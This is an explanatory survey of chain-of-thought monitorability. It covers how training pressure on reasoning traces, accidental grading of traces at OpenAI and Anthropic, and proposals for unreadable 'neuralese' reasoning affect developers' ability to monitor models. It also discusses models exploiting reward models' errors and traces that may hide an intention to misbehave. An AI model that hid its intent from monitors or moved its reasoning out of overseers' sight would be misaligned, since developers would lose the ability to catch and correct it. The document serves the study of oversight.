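After following the training of o3 and GPT-5.1, OpenAI also concluded that reinforcement learning at its present scale doesn't seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. One reader pointed out that, despite the average result, monitorability fell on tasks the models could do with less reasoning, where their traces became shorter during training. If stronger models need written steps for fewer tasks, this decline could spread to more tasks even if nobody trains them to hide anything.

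Outsiders can now check some of these measurements because OpenAI has released datasets and code. It has also added results for o3 and several GPT-5 models to the accompanying reports. Other researchers can't repeat all the evaluations, because some rely on private or restricted data.

### Keeping graders away from the trace

A model's trace can contain information that its developers penalise in the final answer, such as an intention to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this as an opportunity for safety, because a monitor can read the trace and block or flag the action. It also warns that the trace doesn't show all of the model's reasoning.

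Training pressure on a model's visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. OpenAI therefore aims not to let graders, the models that assign rewards, score reasoning traces during reinforcement learning. Graders have still scored them by accident while OpenAI was training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

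Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed far fewer of Opus 4.6's traces, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after that earlier error.

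DeepSeek deliberately graded some of R1's reasoning. Its safety model scored the reasoning trace as well as the final summary, and its language reward applied directly to the trace. DeepSeek used its helpfulness model to score only the summary, to interfere less with the reasoning.

Training still puts some pressure on reasoning traces when graders don't see them, because a correctness reward makes a trace more likely when it leads to the right answer, whatever the trace contains. The developers avoid rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, but they also don't reward it for reporting its reasons.

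OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The case for leaving predictors as predictors

Some researchers would prefer to rely less on reinforcement learning, which Demski calls "an inherently more dangerous technology" in *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*. He argues that a model trained only to predict text has learned something true about the world, namely what people write and in what circumstances. He thinks developers compromise this when they train the model further to be a chatbot.

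He gives loss of variety as an example. When he asked Claude for story ideas, he kept getting the same five, even after changing the prompt. Chatbots also tend to reuse certain names for characters, such as "Elara". He suspects that rewards are part of the cause, since training can repeatedly reinforce even a slight preference for one name. A KL penalty hasn't prevented this, perhaps because developers usually measure the divergence in the wrong direction for preserving variety.

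Variety also helps people detect invented facts. If someone asks a model for a citation several times, an invented one should change each time, while a real one should stay the same. A model that has lost its variety may repeat the same invented citation every time, making it look real. Demski would train models on tasks such as producing baby names from a given year in their true proportions, hoping that they would learn to sample properly in general.

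Under his proposal, the model could still write a reasoning trace before it answers, but he would want the trace's effect not to depend on its wording. Adding a paraphraser to Kokotajlo's scheme has a similar aim.

He would also build a chatbot by conditioning, for example by having the predictor generate text by an author whose goals match humanity's. He suggests comparing this character with agents trained by reinforcement learning, but hasn't run the experiment.

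A reader offered some evidence that predictors can already do much of what chatbots do. The reader described an experiment in which researchers replaced a predictor's tokens, where it was least certain, with those of a model that had received further training. With fewer than 10% of its tokens replaced, the predictor matched the further-trained model on benchmarks. The replacements were often transitional phrases. This may not apply to models like R1-Zero, which improved greatly in mathematics through reinforcement learning.

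The opposing view is that reinforcement learning has moved more of the reasoning into text that people can read. In an online exchange about reasoning models, one writer worried that rewarding successful traces encourages long-range planning, superhuman abilities and traces containing information that only the model can interpret. Her opponent would rather reach a given level of ability with a weaker predictor that reasons in writing than with a stronger one that does all its reasoning internally.

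They were making different comparisons. The opponent agreed that adding reinforcement learning to a particular model probably makes it riskier, and gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its reasoning version as an example, but he was comparing two equally capable models. The first comparison matters more if developers would otherwise stop at a weaker model without reinforcement learning, and the second matters more if they would build a larger predictor until it was just as capable. He expected commercial and political incentives to keep capabilities research going.

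### Imitating good answers through unreadable reasoning

A 2026 forum post proposes giving up readable traces to use imitation more widely. Its author distinguishes tasks that a program can grade exactly, such as code with tests, from tasks that it can't, such as inventing a joke. To grade jokes, developers usually train a reward model on human ratings, and the joke-writing model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors. The author thinks most tasks relevant to making AI systems behave well are of the second kind.

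Imitation avoids the problem because people only have to supply good jokes, not score the model's attempts, so training can't reward the model for fooling a judge. But the reasoning that comes before the joke is hard to train. Ordinary imitation training calculates how a small change to each of the model's parameters would change the loss. In a written reasoning trace, that calculation stops at each sampled word. If the sampled word is "dog", a small change to the parameters makes "dog" slightly more or less probable but doesn't change the word in the trace.

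The author would therefore have the model reason in activations, the lists of numbers that a network calculates internally. Researchers often call this kind of reasoning "neuralese". A small change to the parameters changes these numbers slightly, and the calculation can follow that change from one step to the next until it reaches the answer. If h is the hidden reasoning and a* a good answer, training lowers

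−log P(a* | x, h)

by adjusting the parameters that produced h as well as those that produced the answer. The technique, backpropagation through time, is much older than current language models.

The author admits that this reasoning would be much harder for people to interpret, but expects it to be good for safety overall because developers would need fewer reward models. The author still expects to need reinforcement learning for agents that use tools. The method would train only the reasoning between an agent's actions.

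One commenter replied that written traces can serve the same objective. Developers can reward each trace by the log-probability it gives to the good answer, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues did. The post's author thought this reward would give too little information and probably require more examples. The commenter accepted that following the gradient through activations takes less computation, but doubted that it needs fewer examples. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments on long proofs, the traces collapsed, which suggests that written traces have problems too.

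The same objection raises a question about safety. If both methods lower the same loss, any difference in how well the resulting models behave must come from how the methods search for a solution. A commenter said the post assumed this difference without arguing for it. The author answered that the main advantage was practical. If the written alternative is too inefficient, developers will choose between reward models and unreadable reasoning, and only reward models can be fooled.

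Others defended the readable trace because part of the reasoning has to pass through it, which gives developers some view of how the model reached its answer, even though much of the computation happens elsewhere. Another commenter suggested hiding the trace from the reward model, so that the reasoning model couldn't use it to manipulate the grading and any attempt to cheat would have to appear in the output.

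The values in the calculation can also shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control when it runs back through many steps. There are known fixes, but the author concedes they may not be enough.

In the comments, the author raised another problem, which affects tasks with many good answers. Suppose there are 1,000 equally good ideas for a short story, and the training example uses one of them at random. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the ideas has a loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A model that settles on one idea with 99% confidence usually picks a different idea from the one in the example, and its average loss is about 11.5. Training therefore discourages the model from choosing an idea and developing it, which is how a person would normally write a story.

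The proposal trains the model to imitate people's answers but not their reasoning. The loss doesn't depend on whether the hidden steps resemble human thought, and developers couldn't easily read them to find out.

Reasoning that people can't read has also become a practical concern. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times before writing a token. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed because they feared other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read the models' reasoning. They were not necessarily alarmed that the design makes Astra itself harder to monitor. Kokotajlo raised the same concern about other companies with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.
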